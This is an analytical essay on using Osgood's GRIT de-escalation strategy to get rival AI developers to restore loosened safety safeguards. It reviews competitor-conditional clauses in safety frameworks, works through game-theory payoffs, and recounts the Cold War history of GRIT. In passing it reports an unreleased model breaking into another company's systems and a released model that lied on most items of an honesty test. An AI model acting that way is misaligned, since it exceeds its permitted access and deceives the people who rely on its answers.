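# Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT) as a Way for AI Developers to Restore Relaxed Safeguards

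## How AI developers loosen safeguards in response to rivals, and why the safeguards do not return by themselves

Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT) is a strategy for reversing an arms race without waiting for a treaty. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed it in 1962 with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. One side announces a small conciliatory step, takes it, and then takes bigger ones as the other side reciprocates. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have a problem that looks broadly similar. Each spends money and time on keeping its models from doing serious harm while competing with others that may spend less. Several have put in writing that they may do less if a rival does. If they all loosen their safeguards, someone has to be the first to restore them, and a developer that does so alone may lose customers and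 fall behind. Osgood did not design GRIT for companies, and whether it would work for them is an open question. The question matters only if developers do loosen safeguards in response to rivals and something then keeps them from restoring those safeguards.

### Safeguards and safety frameworks

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon, and run separate programs called classifiers that scan conversations and block harmful content the model fails to refuse. They restrict the riskiest abilities to customers they have vetted. They guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Holding back a release until testing ends is also a safeguard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026,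 lists the company's own measures by stage: sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse when the public gets it.

OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival that skips the monitoring can use that computing for something else.

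A safety framework is a developer's published policy on the safeguards it will apply at each level of model capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical example, covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate at that level.

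By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published a framework of this sort. These frameworks began as voluntary commitments but have become less so. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the major American developers promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to keep and follow their frameworks, and that laws in California and New York require frontier developers to publish one and follow it. Developers still decide what their frameworks contain and can change them.

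### Clauses that tie one developer's safeguards to another's

OpenAI did rewrite its framework in April 2025, and added a competitor-conditional clause: a provision that lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival operates with weaker ones. The trigger is a rival's release of a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, on four conditions:

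1. It has rigorously confirmed that the rival really has done this.
2. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to back that up.

Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of OpenAI's warning that it "may adjust our requirements". That line omits the conditions, which OpenAI gave in the next sentence of its announcement. Suppose two developers both honour the fourth condition, which sets a floor on safeguards, and judge each other correctly. The developer with the weaker safeguards cannot cite the stronger one to justify loosening its own, so the loosening stops after one move. A relaxation cascade, in which one developer's loosening leads others to loosen in turn, therefore requires either a rival that accepts no such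 floor or two developers that each believe the other is the careless one.

Unfortunately, the second of these is easy to imagine. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, sets out what a developer would need to know before using such a clause. The developer would have to establish how capable the rival's model is, which developers struggle to do even for their own models. It would also have to know the rival's safeguards, some of which are secret and some of which leave no trace in a model's behaviour. Bias skews these judgements in one direction, since people tend to overrate their own precautions and underrate a competitor's.

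The argument for the clause is that if a terrorist can already get help from an unguarded model, guarding a second one makes the world little safer. Williams and colleagues accept the intuition but point out that it assumes the terrorist knows about the unguarded model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using the two together. The argument is weaker still for accidents, because harm from bad medical advice, for example, grows with the number of people who receive it. And if one poorly guarded model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is about 2%. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

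Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) weigh their own risk against competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what currently available tools, including freely downloadable models, can already do. Amazon's wording is vaguer and may not refer to rivals' models. Meta counts a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model, which nearly makes the comparison part of its definition of danger. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September 2025 but kept statements that it may adjust the security around a model's weights if public models of similar ability have weaker security, and that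 some measures have limited social value unless the whole field applies them.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has changed the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by recalling a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. From October 2024, the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment itself. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) splits the old list of duties into what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and what it thinks the whole industry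 should do, to which it "cannot commit" on its own. The two can differ widely. For AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers secure their model weights against even very well-resourced attackers, while its own plan is to carry out ambitious research projects on security.

Anthropic's remaining duty to delay depends on its rivals, under conditions set out in an appendix. Anthropic will delay development and release if it has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay will last until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, until it matches them. If one competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar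 cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic has not committed to delay if several developers are close together and even one of them is careless, which is the situation in which safeguards are most likely to slip. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but it does not commit to doing so.

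OpenAI's competitor clause was still in its Preparedness Framework when the company last applied the framework in public. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach, and in September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company used it to rate a model as Critical for the first time. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced a rewrite in August, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The rewritten Preparedness Framework may not keep the competitor clause.

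### What developers have actually loosened

So far, the clear losses are in what developers promise. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. In the revision that added the competitor clause, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list of topics for further research. In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard has to withstand, arguing that the dangers in question did not depend on such insiders.

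Developers have also kept rules on paper but bent them in practice. The examples here come from Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks such changes. They are a critic's selection, but they are specific. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released one that lied 71.9% of the time, on the grounds that the model was meant for coding. When Google launched a much stronger version of Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, it pointed to evaluations of the earlier model, and when pressed said it had run further tests. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first with a High rating for cybersecurity, without clearly meeting its requirement for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. It called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement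 applied only to models that can also act independently for long stretches. The framework's description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy, which gives that reading a little support, but the requirement itself includes no such condition.

No developer formally invoked a competitor-conditional clause in any of these episodes, and no public invocation is known. OpenAI's own terms would require it to announce one. The passages that Williams and colleagues quote from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon do not require an announcement, so those companies could invoke a clause unnoticed. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the case it feared, a careful developer pausing while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen", and kept the sentence in July.

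A full relaxation cascade is therefore hypothetical, but the competitive pressure behind it is well documented. Anthropic provides the best evidence. It justified its February policy rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, and Gallagher quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, saying that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described enormous pressure under the old rules to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Anthropic loosened its policy in anticipation, without a rival having to relax its safeguards first.

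Meanwhile, some safeguards got stronger. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its own biological weapons filters almost three months early. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and put some training on hold. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models in late November. These steps are evidence against a simple collapse in AI safety, but a company can reverse them within a month, and the promises that would have made reversal embarrassing have weakened.

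### Why nobody wants to restore first

Suppose the cascade has happened and two developers have relaxed the same safeguard. Each must now decide whether to restore it without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented numbers that stand for everything a developer cares about, including revenue, its place in the race and the chance of a disaster. In each cell, the developer's payoff comes first and the rival's second.

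| | Rival restores | Rival stays relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restores** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer stays relaxed** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers most prefer to restore their safeguards together. Restoring alone is the worst outcome for a developer, because it accepts the safeguard's drawbacks and loses customers to its rival, while the danger from the rival's model remains.

Let *p* be the probability, in the developer's eyes, that the rival will restore. The expected payoffs are:

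- restoring: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- staying relaxed: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restoring safeguards is at least as good as leaving them relaxed when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which gives *p* ≥ 2/3. A developer who thinks the rival has a 50% chance of restoring expects 2 from restoring and 2.5 from leaving its safeguards relaxed, so it leaves them relaxed, even though it would most like both developers to restore.

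Game theorists call this an assurance game: each side prefers mutual restraint but will restrain itself only if it expects the other to do so. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both developers have restored their safeguards and one where both have relaxed them. In either case, a developer that switches alone does worse, getting 3 instead of 4 by relaxing or 0 instead of 2 by restoring. Safeguards therefore do not return by themselves. Each developer sees that its rival has relaxed, concludes that *p* is low and keeps its own safeguards relaxed, which leads the rival to the same conclusion. This can happen even if neither is reckless or greedy. Safeguards are also easier to abandon than to restore, because a developer will abandon one if its doubt about the rival's restraint is just over one in three, but to restore one it needs two-in-three confidence that a visibly relaxed rival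 will do the same.

More rivals make safeguards harder to restore. If a developer gets its payoff of 4 only when five others also restore theirs, and they decide independently, it has to be about 92% sure of each one to be two-thirds sure of all five. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors once *all* of them have strong safety measures has this problem. If every developer had made the same promise, they could all keep it while leaving their safeguards relaxed, each waiting for the others.

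If a developer that stays relaxed while its rival restores gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it wins the rival's customers, staying relaxed is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*. Restoring is then at least as good only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + 3*p*, which would require *p* to be at least 2, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a developer certain that its rival will restore does better by staying relaxed, 5 against 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint. In a single round, reassuring a developer that its rival will restore therefore gives it no reason to restore too.

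Rivals can sustain cooperation when they face the same choice repeatedly. The best-known strategy for doing so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies whatever the other side did last. Suppose a developer values each round at a fraction *w* of the one before it. Against a tit-for-tat rival, steady restraint earns 4 every round, for a total of 4/(1 − *w*). Relaxing safeguards permanently earns 5 in the first round and 2 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint does at least as well as relaxing when *w* is at least 1/3, so it does not require much patience.

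Tit-for-tat protects cooperation that already exists, but it can't restore safeguards that both developers have relaxed. If each copies the other's last move, the safeguards will stay relaxed forever. One developer has to break the pattern by restoring safeguards when its rival has done nothing to deserve it. Osgood's strategy is to do this in steps small enough that the developer can withstand getting no response.

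### Which game the companies are playing

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Its evidence is that everyone would be safer slowing down together and that anyone who slows alone risks defeat. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 that made the same point about competitive pressure. But that is true of both games, and in both versions of the table a developer that restores its safeguards alone gets a payoff of 0. The games differ in how a developer would fare if its rival restored safeguards and it did not, and the petition does not help determine that.

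Some signs point to an assurance game. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing AI development is in everyone's interest. Anthropic's appendix comes close to stating assurance-game preferences, in that the company would be careful if the others were, even if this meant delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), goes further and argues that careful developers benefit from being careful. He says recruits choose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then become interested in the practice. If so, a developer gains less than it seems by keeping its safeguards relaxed while a rival restores its own.

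A developer's statement that it would restore its safeguards if its rivals did the same is weak evidence, both for readers and for those rivals. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma, which would gain by keeping its safeguards relaxed whatever its rivals did, would say the same thing. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for both collective action among developers and government measures that shift incentives. Companies that only needed reassurance about their rivals would have less need for the government measures.

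The game probably changes with the safeguard. A filter against biological weapons requests annoys few paying customers, so a developer gains little by leaving it off after its rival has switched it back on, and the 3 seems about right. If a developer delays a flagship model by three months, however, a rival that does not delay may take the market, so the 5 looks realistic, or low. The game probably changes with the developer as well, and Anthropic and xAI may not have the same table. This is inference, since nobody outside the companies can observe the payoffs. It suggests starting with safeguards like the filter, where a rival's doubts are the main obstacle and a visible step can reduce them.

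### Why the climb is slower than the fall

A developer can drop a safeguard in an afternoon and then need months to restore it, for reasons that have little to do with what the rival is thinking. The table leaves out this difference, since in it restoring a safeguard is as easy as dropping one.

Customers get used to the looser model. If a business has built a product on a model that answers certain security questions, restoring the filter will break the product, and the business will blame the developer. A developer that had never offered those answers would not have this problem. The business may also be able to switch to a competitor easily. Developers can reduce the disruption by exempting trusted users, as Anthropic already does with some of its filters, but then someone has to vet the users.

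Safeguards also depend on staff who know how to test and maintain them, and a company that has cut back has usually given those staff other work. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026; OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Anthropic compared its automated system for attacking its own filters with the results of outside testers over nearly five months. A company that let such a system lapse would have to hire staff and then make a similar comparison before it could trust the replacement.

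Safeguards are hardest to restore after a model's weights are released. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter for every user at any time. Once it publishes the weights, people can remove the refusals from their own copies, and the developer can't change those copies. The release also lowers the standard for other developers. Google DeepMind's framework allows weaker security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security, and those models will remain public. OpenAI's clause has a related gap because it sets four conditions for lowering a safeguard but none for restoring it.

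## Osgood's rules for reversing an arms race

Osgood was trying to break a similar deadlock between the United States and the Soviet Union. He was a University of Illinois researcher who studied how people attach meaning to words, and he thought much of the trouble came from how each side interpreted the other. He set out his remedy in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) and was still restating it in the 1980s.

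### Why defence looks like attack

Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, traced arms races to a habit he called psycho-logic. People prefer beliefs that fit together, so those who see their own side as kind and fair assume the other side is cruel and unfair. They then interpret the same act in opposite ways depending on who does it. A government may consider it acceptable to send troops to a friendly country on its enemy's border, but be outraged when the enemy does the same. Weapons that one side builds for defence therefore look to the other like preparations for attack. The other side builds more of its own, and the first side takes these as proof that it was right to be afraid.

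Fear also makes the race harder to stop. Osgood argued that people under heavy stress fall back on their strongest habits, so leaders are least likely to find a new idea when they most need one. Immediate, concrete rewards, such as an arms contract, also influence people more than a remote possibility such as nuclear war.

The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which Osgood argued that two powers so quick to copy each other's hostile moves might copy friendly ones too. Early that year, the Soviet Union had returned the surviving crew of an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane, and President Kennedy had repeated that American U-2 spy flights were over. Osgood saw a marked change afterwards in how each country's editorials portrayed the other. This is weak evidence, because friendlier editorials don't show that either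 country would reduce its weapons.

Osgood described deliberate escalation as having four features. One side acts without waiting for an agreement, each step pushes the opponent to respond, the steps grow gradually, and they raise tension. GRIT keeps the first three features but uses steps that reduce tension.

A simple model helps to show what that reversal has to change. *Escalation and Deescalation*, a textbook chapter on conflict, uses two equations that closely follow Lewis Fry Richardson's work on arms races:

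- *dP/dt* = *rO* − *uP* + *h*
- *dO/dt* = *rP* − *uO* + *h*

Here *P* and *O* measure how coercively a party and its opponent are acting, and the left-hand sides are how fast those levels are rising. The number *r* is how strongly each side reciprocates, *u* is how strongly it restrains itself whatever the other does, and *h* is its hostility. If *u* is greater than *r*, both sides settle at *h*/(*u* − *r*), which is 10 with the chapter's values of *r* = 0.3, *u* = 0.8 and *h* = 5.

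If one side drops to zero in a single gesture and nothing else changes, its level immediately starts to climb again at a rate of 0.3 × 10 + 5 = 8, and both sides end up back at 10. If one side instead loses its hostility permanently while the other stays as hostile as before, the levels settle at about 2.7 and 7.3. The hostile side becomes about a quarter less coercive only because it has less to reciprocate. If its hostility then halves, the levels fall to about 1.4 and 3.6. This arithmetic proves nothing about real governments, but it fits Osgood's complaint that most conciliatory moves in recent history had been one-off gestures with no change of policy behind them.

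### The ten rules

Osgood noticed the acronym GRIT while doodling at a conference in the early 1960s, and liked its suggestion of determination and patience. In his 1983 version, Osgood sorted the rules by purpose. Four of them keep the side that takes the steps secure:

1. Keep the ability to inflict unacceptable nuclear retaliation. Osgood wanted each side to hold only the minimum force this requires, and to make clear that the force exists for retaliation.
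2. Keep the ability to meet a conventional attack with a conventional response of suitable scale. Forces should stay roughly equal where the two sides confront each other, though both can shrink. Steps should begin in the calmest regions.
3. Fit the risk of each step to the answers so far. After a genuine answer of adequate size, the next step can be larger. Otherwise it should carry about the same risk as the last.
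4. Vary the kind of step and its location. This avoids weakening any one area, and it avoids pressing the opponent so steadily in one area that it has few ways to respond.

Three rules encourage the opponent to answer:

5. Show a sincere intention to reduce tension, and signal the complete change of policy at the start. Osgood thought that threats and promises each destroy the credibility of the other, so a government cannot mix them.
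6. Announce each step publicly in advance, as part of a deliberate policy. Advance notice makes the step less alarming and helps the opponent interpret it. The first step must not be large and sudden, because the opponent may think that the initiator has lost confidence and become more aggressive.
7. Invite an answer, but leave its form open. If the initiator specifies exactly what it wants, the invitation becomes a demand, with an implied threat of retaliation.

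The last three show that the steps are genuine:

8. Carry out each announced step on schedule, whether or not the opponent has committed itself to an answer.
9. Continue for a considerable period even if no answer comes.
10. Make each step as unambiguous and as easy to verify as possible. Early steps carry little risk, so they are a good opportunity to reduce suspicion and resistance to inspection.

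The first two rules protect the initiator's retained capacity, which keeps it secure if the opponent exploits a step. Without that capacity, it would be reckless to promise to act on schedule and continue even if the opponent does not reciprocate.

Osgood let the opponent choose how to respond for a psychological reason. He believed that nothing softens an opponent as much as reciprocating voluntarily. A government that has just made a conciliatory move has to explain it to itself and its public, and may come to see its rival as worth conciliating. If the rival demanded the move, the government can explain it as a response to pressure. Osgood gave little evidence for this effect.

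Osgood changed the list over the years. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six of the rules from the 1962 book. One of them, which Osgood had dropped by 1983, was that the opponent should be unable to predict the field, place or timing of a step until it was announced. Presumably this was to stop the opponent from preparing to exploit the step. In the 1962 wording, the initiator also had to carry on despite events elsewhere that raised tension. According to the arms control researcher Bidgood, Osgood's 1980 list of ten criteria put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defects.

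### One round, with its three branches

As a procedure, the rules come to this:

1. Work out what forces you need to retaliate and to defend yourself, and leave them alone.
2. Choose a small step outside that reserve, one that the opponent can check and could match with something similar.
3. Announce the step and its date, explain that it belongs to a policy of reducing tension, and invite an answer of any kind.
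4. Take the step on that date.
5. Look at what the opponent does, and choose the next step accordingly:
   - If the opponent answers, take a somewhat larger step.
   - If the opponent ignores you, take another step of about the same risk, preferably in a different field.
   - If the opponent exploits the step, use your reserve to restore the balance in that place, without going further, and continue elsewhere.

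Osgood's 1983 list covers the first two branches directly. It has no separate rule for exploitation, so the third branch is inferred from the reserves he wanted the initiator to keep and his insistence on persistence.

In 1961 Osgood suggested, among other things, withdrawing from some foreign bases. As an invented example, suppose the United States has ten bomber bases abroad. Its planners establish that its submarines and home-based missiles could retaliate even without those bases, and they pick one in a region where the two sides rarely clash. In January the president announces that the base will close on 1 June as the first step in a policy of reducing tension, and invites the Soviet Union to respond however it chooses. On 1 June the bombers leave, and foreign observers inspect the empty runway.

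The Soviet Union might then withdraw a division from Hungary. This differs from closing a bomber base but has the same purpose, so the United States counts it as reciprocation and closes two more bases. If the Soviet Union does nothing, the United States takes another step of similar risk, such as ending a naval patrol. If the Soviet Union moves its own bombers into the region, the United States sends back enough forces to restore the balance there. It does not cancel the naval step or send bombers to other regions as punishment.

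Osgood compared the process to pounding steadily on a nail, but he did not say how many steps could go unanswered before the initiator should stop. Steps of equal risk add up. A government that closes a base every three months without an answer has closed four in a year, even if no single closure looked dangerous. Taking steps in different fields spreads the loss, and the reserve limits it. Until the initiator reaches that limit, the opponent can collect concessions without giving anything in return.

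Responding to exploitation is also hard to reconcile with Osgood's warning against mixing threats and promises. Bombers returning to the region will look like a threat, and the Soviet Union may conclude that the whole policy was insincere. The United States can reduce this risk by stating at the start which forces it is keeping and what would make it use them. Osgood wanted this kind of openness about nuclear retaliation, and the same reasoning seems to apply to smaller responses.

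### How GRIT differs from tit-for-tat and gradualism

Tit-for-tat, as described earlier, can't restart cooperation once both sides have abandoned it. *Escalation and Deescalation* compares this to a Sicilian vendetta, which continues until somebody takes a first step towards reconciliation. The chapter describes a version of tit-for-tat that can end the cycle by allowing an occasional unilateral concession. GRIT opens with a similar concession, but Osgood has the side making it announce it, because an unexplained concession in the middle of a feud could easily look like a mistake or a trick.

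GRIT is also better than tit-for-tat at starting cooperation, but worse at limiting losses to a committed exploiter. In the earlier assurance game between two AI developers, one that restores its safeguards first gets 0 instead of 2 in that round. If its rival plays tit-for-tat, the rival restores its own safeguards in the next round, and the first developer makes up the loss by getting 4. If the rival never reciprocates, a developer following GRIT loses 2 in every round for as long as it persists, while one playing tit-for-tat would relax its safeguards again after a single round.

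The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a related strategy, which he called gradualism. It begins with limited, largely symbolic gestures that require nothing in return and are meant to improve the atmosphere enough to make progress on weapons possible. The Harvard Crimson's *'Gradualist' Stresses Synchronized Peace* reports a talk in which he recommended reducing conventional arms before nuclear arms, because he thought armed subversion relied on conventional weapons and could lead to a larger war.

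Osgood also included cultural and scientific initiatives, but he did not reserve an opening phase for symbolic gestures. His early steps could be military as long as the risk was small. A government loses little if its opponent ignores a symbolic gesture, which makes such gestures easier to defend at home. They are also weaker evidence of good intentions, because a government with hostile plans can make them too. In 1961, Osgood suggested making the American early warning system work in both directions, which would presumably mean warning the Soviet Union of American launches as well. A government planning a surprise attack could hardly accept that. Game theorists call such an act a costly signal. It shows good intentions because a side with bad intentions would lose too much by doing it.

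### Early objections

The most common complaint was that such steps were a form of surrender. In 1962 Osgood published an essay in *The Liberal Papers*, a collection that came out of a study group of Democratic congressmen. Time's *Throwing the Book* reports that the Republican Senate leader, Everett Dirksen, said the book could be renamed "Our American Munich". His charges concerned the status of China and Taiwan, the demilitarisation of West Germany and the future of NATO, so they were not really about GRIT. Osgood's essay accused American policymakers of seeing the world in black and white. Time replied that the book's contributors also oversimplified it, by painting both sides in similar shades of grey.

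This objection is serious because GRIT assumes that the opponent is at least partly driven by fear. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Deterrence Under Fire* (1962), an attack on critics of deterrence in general, argues instead that Soviet hostility arose because American forces stood in the way of an empire, and that a policy of "timidity and weakness" would help bring on the war its supporters feared. It cites the Soviet Union's resumption of nuclear tests in August 1961, during a moratorium, as evidence of bad faith.

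Osgood cared who won the Cold War, as the title of his earlier essay, *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (1959), makes clear. He answered the charge of weakness by arguing that the initiator keeps its ability to retaliate and starts with steps too small to look desperate. He accepted that GRIT involves risk but said that it "comes in small packages". He argued that escalating against a nuclear power is riskier, and that remaining at a high level of tension is also dangerous.

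That reply addresses how much the initiator can lose, but not why an opponent that wants to expand whether or not it feels safe would reciprocate. In the textbook model, if one side escalates regardless of what the other does, the other also escalates without limit, despite its conciliatory intentions. At most, GRIT could reveal such an opponent's aims at a tolerable loss to the initiator.

Horowitz's 1965 essay *Unilateral Initiatives* made a more theoretical complaint, calling the approach a strategy in search of a theory. Deterrence at least had one, that peace comes from armed strength, while supporters of disarmament assumed that some kind of consensus was possible. In his view, supporters of unilateral initiatives made the doubtful assumptions that the American and Soviet systems were converging, that altruism was as strong as self-interest, and that officials would behave rationally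 under stress. He was criticising Osgood alongside Bertrand Russell, Erich Fromm and Mulford Sibley, and parts of the criticism fit Osgood poorly. Osgood's theory starts from the irrationality of people under stress, and his rules are not very altruistic, since they forbid any step that would leave the initiator unable to defend itself.

Horowitz's stronger objection was that the Cold War was a conflict of national interests. Two governments that both want control of Berlin will still want it after they stop misreading each other. Osgood could reply that reducing tension makes a political settlement easier, but his rules don't provide one. Horowitz thought agreements between the two powers should often come first and create the conditions for unilateral steps. Still, he credited unilateral pressure with helping to produce the hot line between Washington and Moscow and the 1963 test ban, and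 he thought it was too early to abandon the strategy.

He also pointed out that workers in weapons factories might fear peace because their jobs depended on the arms race. Osgood blamed the arms industry and the military for keeping the public frightened, but none of his rules explains how a government should deal with opposition at home. Etzioni gave this more thought. He considered it hopeless to educate the whole American public and wanted to organise voters through churches and unions instead.

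A more recent objection applies even when GRIT appears to be working. Bidgood, who favours using GRIT between the United States and Russia, cites Wheeler's point that nothing in the strategy ensures that an opponent who proves trustworthy on small matters will stay so as the stakes rise. The temptation to cheat grows with each round. A patient opponent could answer several small steps honestly to exploit a large one, and until then its behaviour would look exactly like a sincere partner's.

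## How large each step should be

Osgood wanted early steps to be small and later ones larger, but he didn't specify how large any step should be. Game theorists have since modelled both parts of that advice. A real company can't calculate a step size from their models, because nobody knows the payoffs, but the models show what the right size depends on and why a step can be too small as well as too large.

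### What dividing the jump changes

In the earlier payoff table, two developers with relaxed safeguards each have a payoff of 2. Suppose one of them considers restoring its safeguards first, in full view of its rival. It gains 2 if the rival matches it (going from 2 to 4) and loses 2 if the rival doesn't (going from 2 to 0). Let *p* be the probability that the rival matches. Restoring is at least as good as staying relaxed when 2*p* ≥ 2(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 1/2. The earlier threshold was 2/3 because both developers chose at the same moment, so one that stayed relaxed could get 3 if its rival restored. Here the rival waits for the first developer to move, so staying relaxed brings only the current 2.

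Suppose the developer puts *p* at 0.3. Its expected gain from restoring everything is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and its expected loss is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so it refuses.

Now suppose the developer first restores only a tenth of its safeguards, and that this step carries a tenth of the gain or loss. If the rival ignores the step, the developer stops, having lost 0.2. If the rival matches it, the developer concludes that the rival is reliable and restores the rest, which the rival also matches. The expected gain is still 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, but the expected loss is now 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the developer goes ahead.

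For a first step that restores a fraction *s*, the same comparison is 2*p* ≥ 2*s*(1 − *p*), which gives *s* ≤ *p*/(1 − *p*). If a developer puts the chance at 0.3, its first step can be up to 43% of the full restoration. At 0.1, the limit is about 11%.

A small step taken alone needs the same odds as a large one, so the step's size does not by itself explain this improvement. Restoring a tenth gains or loses 0.2, so it still needs *p* ≥ 1/2. At *p* = 0.3, its expected value is 0.06 − 0.14 = −0.08. A developer that took ten such steps whatever the rival did would lose 0.8 on average, the same as it would lose by restoring everything at once.

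Stopping after the first unanswered step limits the loss but does not eliminate it. Suppose each step has an independent 30% chance of being answered. A developer that stops at the first silence then takes about 1.4 steps on average and loses about 0.11, instead of 0.8.

The plan has an expected gain because an answer to the first step makes the developer more confident that the rival will match the remaining nine tenths. Let *q* be that confidence after one answer. The plan breaks even when 0.3 × 1.8 × (2*q* − 1) covers the 0.08 that the first step loses on average, so the first answer has to raise the developer's confidence from 30% to at least about 57%. The earlier comparison of a 0.6 expected gain with a 0.14 expected loss assumed that it rises to 100%.

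Restoring a safeguard in steps also gives the rival a reason to reciprocate, because a rival that ignores the first of ten steps forfeits the other nine. If the developer restored the whole safeguard at once, the rival would have nothing further to lose by ignoring it. But even a rival with no goodwill has this reason to reciprocate, so its response is weaker evidence of goodwill.

### When an answer proves something

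Suppose the rival is an exploiter: it gets 5, as in the second version of the payoff table, when it stays relaxed while the other developer restores. Measured from mutual relaxation, it gains 2 by matching a full restoration and 3 by ignoring one. The first developer restores a tenth and plans to restore everything else if it gets an answer. The exploiter can do one of two things:

- Ignore the first step. It gains 0.3 and the process ends.
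- Answer the first step and ignore the second. It gains 0.2 and then 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, for a total of 2.9.

The exploiter gives up 0.1 to gain 2.7. The developer gains 0.2 on the first step and loses 1.8 on the second, for a net loss of 1.6. A reliable rival and an exploiter would both have reciprocated the first step, so the developer should have stayed only 30% confident that its rival was reliable. At that level of confidence, it should not have restored the remaining safeguards.

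The larger the first step, the more an exploiter gives up by faking cooperation. If the first step is *s* and the second is the rest, ignoring the first step gains the exploiter 3*s*, while answering it and cheating later gains 2*s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 − *s*. The exploiter reveals itself at once only if *s* is at least 3/4. A developer with 30% confidence can risk a first step of no more than 43%, so no two-step plan works for these two companies.

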